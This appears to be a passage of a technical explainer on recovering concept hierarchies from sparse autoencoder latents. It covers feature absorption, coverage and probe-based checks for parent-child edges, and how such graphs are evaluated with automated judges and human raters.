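|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
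| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |

Latent 1 has the same positive score everywhere, but it doesn't fire between −1 and 1, where both of the other latents outscore it. A parent with strong children can similarly fail to fire exactly where its children do.

One can tell which state applies by counting how often, when the child fires, the parent also fires, has a positive score without firing, or has a score of zero or below. If the parent has a positive score without firing on most of the child's firings, coverage computed from positive scores will show the hidden edge. Most of the absorbed tokens in Zhang and colleagues' sparsest TopK SAEs were of this kind, so many edges there should be recoverable. With a ReLU activation function, a latent fires whenever its score is positive, so counting positive scores separately adds nothing.

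Positive scores are also much less selective than firings. Zhang and colleagues prove an identity that shows the trade-off. Let *C* be the tokens where the concept is present, *P* the tokens where the latent's score is positive, *Q* the tokens where it fires, and *I* the tokens that rank interference removes, which are those in *P* but not in *Q*. Counting both missed tokens and wrongly included ones as errors:

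$$\text{errors}(Q) = \text{errors}(P) + |C \cap I| - |(P \setminus C) \cap I|$$

Suppose the animal latent has a positive score on 60,000 of a million tokens, and 20,000 of those are about animals. TopK removes 1,000 dog tokens and all 40,000 tokens that aren't about animals, so the errors fall from 40,000 to 1,000. Using positive scores instead of firings restores the dog tokens, but also the 40,000 others. The edge from animal to dog can still be tested fairly if the chance baseline is the share of tokens with a positive score (6%), not the share on which the latent fires (1.9%). But a latent with a positive score on nearly every token would cause the same problem as the dense latent, even if it seldom fires.

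When the encoder suppresses a parent's score, one might instead take the dot product of the activation vector with the parent's decoder direction. In the toy model, absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder direction, so this dot product is still 3 on the dog token. One would count the parent as present wherever the dot product exceeds a threshold, perhaps the level at which the parent usually fires. Real directions overlap, so the dot product also picks up pieces of unrelated features. The baseline therefore has to be measured again, and a parent direction that resembles many others will seem to be present almost everywhere.

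### Taking the parent from another dictionary

A small SAE has too few latents to give dogs, cats and horses one each, so if it has an animal latent, that latent is likely to fire on dogs. The same goes for a less sparse SAE, which is under less pressure to limit how many latents fire. One can therefore take parents from the smaller or denser SAE and children from the larger, sparser one, provided both were trained on the same layer. Counting works as before, but with parent firings from one SAE and child firings from the other.

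Suppose the small SAE's animal latent fires on 940 of the 1,000 tokens where the large SAE's dog latent fires, and on 18,500 of the 19,050 tokens where the large SAE's animal latent fires. Its coverage is then 0.94 for the dog latent and 0.97 for the large SAE's animal latent, so it becomes the parent of both in the combined graph. This is a fair description of what the large SAE has learned, although the large SAE's animal latent needs a new label, "animal except dogs".

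One researcher used this approach to build a public collection of trees. Starting from a latent in a narrow SAE, he searched the next wider SAE for latents with a directed masked cosine similarity of at least 0.6, then repeated the search from those latents in an even wider SAE. This cut-off is looser than requiring a coverage of 0.6. When a latent had several parents, he kept only the one with the highest score to make the trees easier to draw. He described the trees as small sets of latents in which he expected absorption to be visible when one reads them side by side, not as the full structure of the model, and that seems the right way to use them.

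The best evidence that mixing dictionaries helps comes from AG-SAE, which Shen and colleagues train together with a graph of its latents. It has four dictionaries, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each reconstructs the activation vector on its own. The graph can connect any two latents, but on Gemma 2 2B only 0.33% of its edges joined latents in the same dictionary. A plausible reason is that only a few latents in a dictionary can fire at once, so it is wasteful for two of them to supply the same direction, while latents in different dictionaries can both supply it without using up each other's places.

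Of the edges between dictionaries of different sizes, 72% had the parent in the smaller dictionary, so taking parents only from the smaller one would miss the other 28%. Dictionary size is still a reasonable guide to generality on average. In the smallest dictionary, 27% of latents were roots with children, compared with 6% in the largest.

A latent in a narrow SAE may cover the dog latent only because it mixes several unrelated concepts or has picked up some of the dog direction through hedging. A dense SAE's latents cover many things simply by firing widely, so these edges need the frequency corrections even more than ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues also tested a graph that links the levels of a Matryoshka SAE using the scaled cosine measure. About 60% of its single-parent edges still predicted firings on new text, and a language model judged 30% of them meaningful from the latents'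 labels. Their comparison graph for a flat SAE reached 72% and 69%. The two graphs differ in both the SAE and the rule for drawing edges, so the cosine measure may not be the cause of the lower scores.

### Testing several parents together

Sometimes no single parent explains the child. Shen and colleagues therefore test a complete set of parents at once. For a candidate set *P*, all the parents must fire together on a large enough share of the child's firings:

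$$P(\text{every latent in } P \text{ fires} \mid c\text{ fires}) \ge \tau$$

The set must also match the child's contribution to the reconstruction. Writing *z* for a latent's activation and *d* for its decoder direction, with averages taken over the tokens where the child fires, the score is

$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}$$

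The empty set scores 0. A candidate set must outscore all its smaller subsets, including the empty set, and every other candidate set of the same size, by a fixed margin. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve, which removes near-copies.

In one example from the AG-SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the child fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents fire on appeal-court language, on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties to a case. Each parent fires on 93 to 98% of the 484 tokens where the child fires, and all three fire together on 442 of them (91%). The child fires on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fire, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fires. So the three together nearly define the child. Removing any one parent lowered the match score on new data from 0.55 to 0.45 or less.

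Judging whole sets works better than assembling them from separately chosen edges. On one fixed dictionary, it raised the share of multi-parent relations that held up on new data from 35% to 66%.

However, the rule can't recover a fully absorbed parent. A set fires only when all its members do, so its coverage can't exceed that of any member. If the animal latent covers 5% of the dog latent's firings, any set that contains it covers at most 5%.

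The match score has a further consequence for hierarchies. For a single parent with constant activations, and with θ as the angle between the two decoder directions, it simplifies to

$$S = \frac{2 z_c z_p \cos\theta - z_p^2}{z_c^2}$$

If the animal latent fires at 3, the dog latent fires at 5 and their directions are perpendicular, the score is −0.36, which is worse than having no parent. The score is positive only when the cosine between the directions exceeds 0.3. A clean pair, where the parent supplies "animal" and the child supplies only what is special to dogs, therefore fails. Pairs pass when the child's direction overlaps the parent's while the parent still fires, which is what partial absorption looks like within a single dictionary.

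That suits the next step of their method, which moves the overlapping part back to the parent. The child's direction is split into δ times the parent's direction plus a remainder *r*, and the contributions are rewritten:

$$z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r + (z_p + \delta z_c)\,d_p$$

The sum doesn't change, but the parent now represents the part that the child had been representing. In a test on a trained SAE, the SAEBench procedure found 15,306 cases of absorption before the update. The update reached 12,607 of them and resolved 10,817, and the overall absorption fraction fell from 42% to 28% with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. The update applies only to latents that have parents in the graph, so it probably missed some of the other 2,699 cases because absorption was complete enough to hide the edge.

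The rewritten formula can't serve as evidence for the edge, because the parent's new activation, *z*<sub>p</sub> + δ*z*<sub>c</sub>, is positive whenever the child fires and δ > 0. Coverage computed from it is therefore always 1, even for a law latent whose direction happens to overlap slightly with the dog latent's.

The same problem appears in a simpler form when someone repairs a parent by pooling latents. Suppose we find that the dog, cat and horse latents have absorbed "animal", and we redefine the animal node as firing whenever any of them or the animal latent fires. The node now covers the dog latent perfectly, but only because it includes the dog latent, and adding the law latent would make it cover that perfectly too. Leaving the dog latent out when testing dog doesn't help, since the cat and horse latents seldom fire on dog tokens and coverage drops back to about 5%. The pooled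 node will also appear to cover the terrier latent, but this only repeats the edge from dog to terrier. Evidence for including the dog latent has to come from something other than these firings, such as a probe or a parent from another dictionary.

Pooling latents is valid when they are pieces of the parent and the child isn't one of them. For example, the latents for a capital L and a lowercase l together cover all of the lemon latent's firings, and pooling them didn't guarantee this. Requiring all parents to fire together would give this pair a coverage of zero, because no token begins with both letters.

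### An SAE whose graph is nearly empty

Some SAE encoders keep related latents from firing together. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed the matching pursuit SAE, which picks one latent at a time and leaves a remainder for the next one to match. After each step, the remainder is exactly perpendicular to the direction just chosen, and Costa and colleagues found that it is often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too. A latent whose direction resembles one already chosen therefore has little left to match. For example, an activation vector might have animal at strength 3 and dog at strength 5, and the dog latent's direction might be an equal mixture of the two. The dog latent's match is 5.66 and the animal latent's is 3, so the algorithm picks the dog latent first. The subtraction removes 4 units of each feature, leaving −1 of animal and 1 of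 dog. The animal latent's match is now −1, so it doesn't fire. If the dog direction had been perpendicular to the animal direction, both latents would have fired.

The coverage graph that Grandien and colleagues built for this SAE was empty on CLIP, and on Gemma 4 it had only one parent and its children. Even a very low cut-off gave an extremely small graph. They suggest that the one-at-a-time procedure is the likely reason. Poor reconstruction can't be the explanation, because this SAE left 6% of the variance on CLIP unexplained, compared with 11% for the flat TopK SAE.

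Yet Costa and colleagues built the SAE to capture hierarchy. They started from earlier findings that parents and children tend to have perpendicular directions in language models, while concepts at the same level can overlap. On artificial data with a known tree, theirs was the only SAE they tested that preserved both patterns. They measured this by comparing decoder directions with the true ones, so the dictionary could contain the tree even if the firings weren't nested.

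The results on real images were worse. In the graph that Grandien and colleagues built for this SAE from masked cosine similarity, the latents were hardly more coherent than random groups of images, which is consistent with the graph's failure to place specific concepts under general ones. There may have been little hierarchy to find on CLIP, but the empty coverage graph is not evidence of this, because it would have been just as empty if there had been a lot.

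## Checking that connected latents share a meaning

Frequency corrections and null models show whether two latents fire together more often than chance, but not why, and the reason may have nothing to do with hierarchy. Finding the reason requires looking at what the two latents represent, either by comparing their directions or by examining the inputs on which they fire.

### Perfect coverage without a shared meaning

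Cao and colleagues describe two bad edges from SAEs for GPT-2 small. In the first, the parent fires on 20% of the test tokens, and those tokens have no readable theme. The parent's decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activation vectors, the direction along which they vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents fire only when the parent does.

If the latents fired independently, coverage would be about 0.2, and a child that fires 1,000 times would fire without the parent about 800 times. In fact, the child never fires without the parent, so Loevinger's H is 1 and lift is 5, which just meets the minimum that Peng and colleagues set. Both measures correctly show that the latents depend on each other, but the parent still has no meaning that its children could share.

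The SAE's design may explain some of this dependence. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, whose assigned parent-child pairs have perfect coverage by construction. Training also periodically moves inactive latents to parents with a large accumulated loss. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens accumulates loss quickly, so it is likely to receive many children regardless of what it represents.

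The second example is the time latent that completely covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" through weak firings. It also completely covers two latents for narrower groups of time words, one of them for "Monday". Because the time latent is not dense, a limit on the parent's firing frequency would not remove its edge to the "Republican" and "Democrat" latent.

Bad edges also appear in SAEs that don't force children to fire with their parents. In a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 80, one parent covered at least 98% of the firings of two latents, only one of which was related to it. But for a flat TopK dictionary with an L0 of 32, Cao and colleagues illustrate only one parent, and its five well-covered children all have related meanings. These examples don't establish how common such errors are in flat dictionaries.

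### Comparing both latents with the child's concept

The decoder directions of a true parent and child can be nearly perpendicular, so the simplest check, comparing the two directions, can miss a real connection. In pairs with perfect coverage, Cao and colleagues found an average absolute cosine similarity between parent and child of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a flat TopK dictionary. The average for random directions in a space of GPT-2 small's size is about 0.03.

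They therefore compare both latents with a third direction, which represents the child's whole concept:

1. Train a linear probe to separate the activation vectors on which the child fires from all the others.
2. Scale the probe's weights to length one and call the result $d_c^*$.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with the child's decoder direction and with the parent's, and keep the smaller value.

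$$S(p,c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ \ d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

Cao and colleagues call this the reconstruction condition, because both latents must help to rebuild the child's concept. Suppose activation vectors on dog tokens contain the animal direction at strength 3 and the dog direction at strength 5, and the probe's direction matches this mixture. Its cosine is 0.86 with the dog latent's direction and 0.51 with the animal latent's, so the pair scores 0.51, the lower of the two. If the animal latent were replaced by an unrelated dense latent whose direction is perpendicular to the probe's, the pair would score 0.

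Both bad edges failed the condition. For each of the ten child latents that the dense parent covered best, the parent ranked only within the top 20,000 of the SAE's 24,576 latents by alignment with the child's probe. The time latent was among those best aligned with the probes for its two time-related children, but scored much lower with the probe for its political child.

The reconstruction condition also fails when used alone. The latent second best aligned with the "Monday" probe fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes, while the time latent came third. Choosing the parent by alignment alone would therefore have put "Monday" under numerical prefixes. Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage ensures the parent is general enough, while the reconstruction condition ensures it is about the same thing as the child.

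### How often flat dictionaries fail the test

To compare SAEs, Cao and colleagues turned the condition into a pass/fail test. A pair passes if both of its decoder directions are among the five in the whole dictionary that align best with the child's probe. For each SAE, they drew 100 parents from the more frequent half of the latents and retrieved the children that those parents covered best.

Substantially fewer pairs passed in flat TopK dictionaries than in Tree SAEs at each L0 from 32 to 80. Cao and colleagues chart the error rates without giving exact figures, so readers have no published percentage to apply to their own graphs. In a separate experiment on flat dictionaries, they ranked the 20 best-covered children of each of 100 parents. Children with higher coverage did better on the test at every sparsity level, so coverage is informative about meaning.

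The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs because their training loss requires the more general latents to rebuild the input by themselves. Cao and colleagues prove, for a simplified pair, that this pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. In practice, some assigned pairs still failed the condition. A top-five rule is also harder for parents to pass in a large dictionary, where more latents compete for the five places.

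### What the probe costs and what it can miss

Each child needs its own probe, but the same probe works for all of that child's candidate parents. The CLIP graph that Grandien and colleagues built for a flat dictionary has about 1,960 latents below its roots, so checking it would take about 1,960 probes. Storing GPT-2 small's activation vectors for a million tokens takes about 3 gigabytes. Rare children are a harder problem. The terrier latent fires 100 times, while its probe has 768 weights, so the probe could easily overfit to those 100 tokens.

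A method that needs less compute is to average the activation vectors on which the child fires and subtract the average over all tokens. In the dog example, the result contains both the animal and the dog direction. With an L0 of 64, this requires no training and takes about 49,000 additions per token, twelve times as many as counting pairs.

The average may also be safer than a probe. In the invented data, the dog direction alone separates dog tokens from everything else, so a probe could ignore the animal direction and give the true parent a score near zero. Cao and colleagues found this problem when they considered using the child's encoder row instead of a probe. They show that, after training, this row is approximately

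$$e_c \approx d_c - k\,d_p, \qquad k = d_c \cdot d_p$$

The child's encoder row has a dot product of $k - k = 0$ with the parent's direction, even for a true parent. In a ReLU SAE, this row and its bias exactly separate the tokens where the child fires from all others, so a probe trained for long enough on the same labels might end up close to the row. This didn't happen in the reported experiments, where the probes aligned with sensible parents, but the result depends on how one trains the probe.

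Neither method removes edges that come from a shared topic. If the dog latent fires only on a dog-walking blog, the chatty-style direction also helps separate those tokens from the rest of the corpus, so the chatty-style latent could pass as a parent. Taking the comparison tokens from the same pages would make the style direction much less useful for separating them.

Absorption leaves the score itself almost unchanged in the toy model, because it changes the child's decoder direction but not the parent's. It can still affect the top-five test, since a terrier latent that has absorbed both "animal" and "dog" resembles the dog concept more than the animal latent does. The table gives each latent's cosine with the concept direction for dog, assuming that "terrier" has a strength of 4:

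| Latent | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| terrier | 0 | 0.82 |
| unrelated dense latent | 0 | 0 |

With full absorption, the dog latent and four such breed latents would fill the first five places, so the true parent would fail. In a very sparse dictionary, it would be better to compare the parent's alignment with that of random latents of similar frequency. If candidates were chosen by coverage, a fully absorbed parent would never reach this check, so the alignment score is more useful there for testing candidates found by the methods for hidden edges.

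### Scoring a graph without labels

Grandien and colleagues score whole graphs of image latents without human labels. Two of their scores concern meaning, and both count two images as similar if a vision encoder such as CLIP gives them similar embeddings.

The first is hierarchical abstractness. For each latent, Grandien and colleagues compute the average similarity between the images on which it fires, giving more weight to images on which it fires strongly. The images that activate a dog latent should be more alike than those that activate an animal latent. The abstractness score is the share of edges for which the child's images are more alike than the parent's, and the score expected by chance is 0.5.

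The second, sibling similarity, averages the embeddings of the 20 images that activate each child most strongly and measures how similar these averages are among children of the same parent. Its chance level depends heavily on the encoder. Two arbitrary latents of the flat dictionary have a similarity of 0.61 on CLIP and 0.03 on DINOv2, so a sibling similarity of 0.65 would be barely above chance on CLIP but far above it on DINOv2.

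Grandien and colleagues checked the two scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose classes already form a hierarchy. The child class was more uniform than its parent in 94% of the edges, and sibling similarity averaged 0.86. This supports the scores for clean concepts but doesn't test them on noisy latents. A meaningless latent that fires on all sorts of images would look very abstract, and so like a good parent. Sibling similarity should identify such a latent, since its children would have little in common.

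Sibling similarity has the opposite weakness, because it is highest when the children are near-duplicates. Grandien and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity of siblings' firings. It averaged only 0.02 in the flat dictionary on CLIP, so near-duplicates can't explain that dictionary's good sibling similarity score. In a Matryoshka design with several levels of sparsity, it averaged 0.32, and about 1,700 latents had a sibling with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5.

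The other four scores use only firings and activation strengths. The flat dictionary did well on the two scores about meaning but badly on most of the rest:

| Score | What it measures | Flat dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's | strong |
| Sibling similarity | how alike the children of one parent are | strong |
| Activation implication | how often the parent fires when the child does | high by construction |
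| Activation dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire | low |
| Refinement frequency | how often at least one child fires when the parent does | low |
| Conditional correlation | whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child | low |

The implication score is plain coverage, and Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that it is high largely because they built the graph from edges with high weighted coverage. They computed the score on new images, so a large drop would reveal edges that had been selected by luck. However, a dense latent would cover unrelated children just as well on new images. A high score therefore shows that the edges are stable, but the latents they connect may still be unrelated in meaning.

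Low dominance would flag the edge from the time latent to the political latent, because the parent fires weakly wherever the child fires. Soft absorption also makes the parent fire weakly, so dominance can't distinguish a false edge from a true one affected by soft absorption. The reconstruction condition can help, because under soft absorption the parent's direction should still align with the child's concept, whereas the time latent's direction didn't align with the political concept.

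Refinement frequency is less informative about any single edge. If dog were the animal latent's only child, the score would be 0.0475, even though the edge is correct. A parent can fire without any of its linked children because its other children are missing from the dictionary or excluded from the graph, which leaves out about two thirds of the flat dictionary's latents.

The averages can also hide bad parents. Grandien and colleagues average the scores over edges, so a parent with many children has more influence on the result. A hub with 300 children would fall just under their limit of 308 and could account for a tenth of the roughly 3,000 edges in the flat dictionary's CLIP graph.

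Grandien and colleagues recommend the scores about meaning for exploring a model's concepts, and the scores about activations for steering with a hierarchy already known to make sense. Computing the scores took about 225 GPU-hours, compared with 65 for training the SAEs, mostly because the first score compares images in pairs.

### Groupings that make no sense

Grandien and colleagues also show groups of latents that fire together without a clear common meaning. Both examples come from the Matryoshka design with several levels of sparsity. In one, the parent fires mainly on birds flying against an open sky, although an automatic naming method labelled it "asheville". Its children include latents for the moon, plants and birds. A shared background of open sky might explain why the moon and birds are grouped together, but neither is a kind of the other.

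In the other example, the parent is labeled "moroccan", and most of its children are noisy. One fires on the placeholder images that websites show when a picture is missing. Grandien and colleagues point out that testing each latent's interpretability could remove such children before anyone builds the graph. That test wouldn't help with the first group, where several latents make sense but their relations don't.

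An SAE with a built-in hierarchy gives the clearest evidence that latents can fire together without sharing a meaning. Its parents and children fire together consistently, yet it scored near zero on abstractness, meaning that in nearly every edge the child's images were no more alike than the parent's. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

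### An automated judge

Wittenmayer and colleagues checked 1,000 edges of their image-patch graph with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. For each latent, the model received the five images with the strongest activations and a copy of each with everything faded except the region where the latent fired. It had to decide whether each latent had a consistent theme and, if both did, which one was the child. A child could be either a kind or a part of its parent.

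The paper's headline result is that the graph had the right direction in 79.8% of cases. That figure describes 376 of the 1,000 edges:

| Judge's verdict | Edges |
|---|---|
| At least one latent had no consistent theme | 273 |
| Both had a theme, but no clear parent-child direction | 351 |
| Clear direction, same as in the graph | 300 |
| Clear direction, opposite to the graph | 76 |

The judge confirmed 30% of the edges it saw. When it found a direction, its rate of agreement with the graph had a 95% interval of about 75% to 84%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that coverage usually makes the more general latent the parent when the relation is easy to see.

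The remaining 70% are not all wrong, because "no clear direction" includes both pairs with no hierarchical relation and pairs for which the images gave too little evidence. Five images are also a poor sample of a general latent. If the animal latent's five strongest images all show dogs, the judge can't tell it apart from a dog latent.

The order of the images may have raised the agreement rate. The instructions gave two examples of a parent and child, dog and golden retriever, and dog and tail, both with the parent first. The paper describes the parent as "concept A", which the judge saw first. If the parent always came first, a judge that tended to follow the order in the examples would agree with the graph too often. Randomising which latent the judge sees first would remove this problem. Including unrelated pairs would show how often the judge reports a parent-child direction where there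 is none.

### Human raters and random pairs

Wittenmayer and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate how well two latents were related on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 990 pairs connected by an edge in the graph and 110 random pairs without an edge. They aimed for five ratings per pair, based on the three images that activated each latent most strongly. The raters judged most of the connected pairs "mostly" or "fully" related.

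The researchers then excluded everyone who had scored any random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. This left 158 raters. The rule removes some careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones, and the risk grows with the number of random pairs they saw. People rated pairs in batches of 20, with two random pairs per batch on average. Someone who picks scores at random has a 40% chance of choosing 4 or 5 each time, and so a 36% chance of being kept after one batch. If a careful person scores 5% of random pairs above 3, perhaps because those pairs really are related, they have a 90% chance of being kept after one batch but only a 36% chance after ten.

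The exclusion probably doesn't inflate the scores for real edges much, because it also removes people who call everything related. But it leaves no scores above 3 for random pairs, which makes them an unfairly low baseline. Wittenmayer and colleagues could have used a few obvious pairs to catch careless raters and kept all the ratings for the random pairs, or reported the results with and without the exclusion.

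Random pairs are also a weak control. Two latents drawn at random from a dictionary of 8,192 will rarely have anything in common, so even latents for cows and fields would look related by comparison. Harder controls would use pairs that often fire together but fall just short of the coverage cut-off, or siblings such as dog and cat. Raters would also need to answer whether one concept is a kind of the other or a part of it, because a person can reasonably call a cow and a field "mostly related".
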